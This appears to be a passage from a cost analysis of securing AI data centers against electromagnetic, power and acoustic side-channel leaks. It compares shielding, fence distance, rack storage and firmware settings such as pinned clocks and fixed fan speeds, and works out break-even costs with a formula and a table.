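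Prefabricated panels and extra shifts would shorten the work. *Effectiveness of Low-Cost Electromagnetic Shielding Using Nail-Together Galvanized Steel* (Williams, Kennedy and McCormack, 1992) reports tests of a structure made of thin steel sheets and ordinary nails, which the US Army had developed to avoid the cost of conventional shields. Even so, the sensible time to shield a hall is before it opens or between two generations of chips. Thiergart and colleagues list facility construction among the measures operators must plan years ahead. The security level they write for comes from a 2024 report in which RAND urged AI companies to start investing at once.

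Moving the fence further out can be cheaper than shielding in open country, but it is poor value in an industrial park. Far from a transmitter, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so going from 20 metres to 200 weakens it by 20 dB. The extra strip around a square site 400 metres across covers about 110 acres. That land would cost $5.5 million in open country at $50,000 an acre, and $110 million in an industrial park at $1 million an acre.

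But 20 dB is far less than 100 dB. Reaching 100 dB by distance alone would take a fence 2,000 kilometres away, and an eavesdropper can recover 20 dB with a better antenna. In a memorandum released by the Office of Senator Wyden (2026), Jaikaran and Benson describe safe zones of many hundreds of feet but also say that antennas can pick up some devices from as far as a mile away. A fence also gives no protection against a receiver hidden inside it or leakage through the power line that crosses it.

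Distance works much better than shielding against slowly changing magnetic fields, which shields barely weaken. The field of a small source falls with the cube of the distance, so at 150 metres it is a millionth as strong as at 1.5 metres. Long power cables are larger sources, and their fields fall more slowly.

An operator should measure emissions at the fence before ordering steel shielding. GAO found US military offices paying for protection without checking whether they needed it. In one case, a contractor objected to building a shielded enclosure estimated to cost at least $500,000. After an evaluation, measures costing about $90,000 were enough. In today's money, that is roughly $275,000 instead of at least $1.5 million.

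### The break-even point

If $K$ is the price of the shield, $n$ the number of years it lasts and $m$ the share of its price that goes on upkeep each year, shielding is cheaper when

$$S = \frac{K}{n} + mK < F,$$

where $F$ is the yearly firmware cost that the shield makes unnecessary. That is less than the full $47 million of the middle case, because some of the settings have to stay.

Fixed clocks are the setting a shield can best replace, because changes in clock speed can be detected from outside the building mainly through radio emissions, which the shield blocks. Software on the same machines can still time the changes, so an operator who doesn't trust that software should keep the clocks fixed. Fixed fan speeds are worth keeping because they cost only $1.3 million a year and the vents let sound out. The operator also still needs a way to hide slow power swings, which the shield doesn't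 hide.

If that something is the power floor, the shield saves little on the reference cluster, because pinned clocks also free the power that the floor needs. Without them, the cluster again runs 2% slower for lack of spare power, which costs $27 million a year, while $F$ is only about $9 million.

Rack storage avoids this problem because it doesn't raise the average draw. The battery parts cost $45 million, or $9 million a year over five years. The operator can then set the GPUs' floor to apply only when average power drops, which costs about $3 million a year if the cluster is idle 5% of the time. With the fixed fans, the total is $13 million a year, so $F$ is $34 million in the middle case. In the high case, with a 6.5% loss and longer idle time, $F$ is about $72 million. In the low case, the floor fits within the spare power even without pinned clocks, and no longer pinning them saves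 about $12 million.

Each 1% of speed lost to pinned clocks costs about $12.1 million a year after the saving in electricity, and using storage with an idle floor costs $2.4 million more than the ordinary floor. With $S$ in millions of dollars, the shield therefore breaks even at a slowdown of

$$L^* = \frac{S + 2.4}{12.1}\ \text{per cent}.$$

| Shield | One-off cost | Life | Yearly cost | Break-even slowdown |
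|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light enclosures, highest parts price | $22 million | 5 years | $4.5 million | 0.6% |
| Welded halls | $200 million | 20 years | $11.6 million | 1.2% |
| Welded halls, with 8% interest | $200 million | 20 years | $22 million | 2.0% |
| Welded halls, scrapped with the chips | $200 million | 5 years | $41.6 million | 3.6% |

The third row is the fairest comparison for a full shield, because the price of a GPU-hour also includes the cost of capital. If pinned clocks cause a 3% slowdown, the central estimate, a welded shield in a new building is cheaper only if the building outlives its first set of chips. Light enclosures are cheaper than pinned clocks in almost every case, even with a few million dollars a year for inspectors, as long as the operator can accept a slow leak.

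The result depends on the value of computing time. At $4.00 per GPU-hour instead of $1.86, the third row breaks even at a slowdown of only 0.9%. But a careful operator who gives slow chips extra power might lose less than 1% to pinned clocks, and then a full shield wouldn't pay for itself at either price. Building to the full standard of a secure government facility, at $990 per square foot, would cost about $500 million and break even at a slowdown of nearly 5% with interest. However, much of that money would go to guards and access control, which a company facing this kind of adversary needs anyway.

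By the same calculation, a liquid-cooled hall of 12,000 square feet needs about 1,100 GPUs for shielding to pay for itself. The shield would cost about $4 million today, or $440,000 a year with interest and upkeep, and in the middle case it saves about $410 per GPU per year, less a little for filters. The true minimum is probably somewhat higher, because the slowest of 1,100 GPUs is usually not as slow as the slowest of 83,000, so pinning costs less per GPU in a small cluster and shielding saves less.

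### Which to choose

Firmware is the better choice for an existing cluster, especially if the protection is needed only for a limited time. Ninety days of the middle case cost about $12 million, and the operator can switch the settings off afterwards. The task force behind Thiergart and colleagues' standard wants AI companies to be able to reach the standard's highest security level within six months of deciding to. That is enough time to load new firmware settings, but not to shield five working data halls. The case for firmware is stronger at a remote site with a wide fence, because distance already reduces some of the risk from radio emissions.

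Shielding without firmware settings suits an operator mainly worried about radio leaks. Its site could be in a city, where outsiders can get close to the building, or could generate its own power inside the fence, leaving no outside supply line to tap. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes today's AI hardware as poorly defended against electromagnetic and power leaks. An operator who needs protection from radio leaks has to buy the shield whatever the settings cost, so any speed it regains by no longer fixing the clocks is an added benefit.

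A new site that expects a state adversary would probably get the best value by combining a shield for radio, rack storage for the training rhythm, a power floor for idle time, fixed fan speeds and free-running clocks. Including interest on the shield, this costs about $35 million a year on the reference cluster, compared with $47 million for the firmware settings alone, and it covers the radio emissions that those settings leave exposed.
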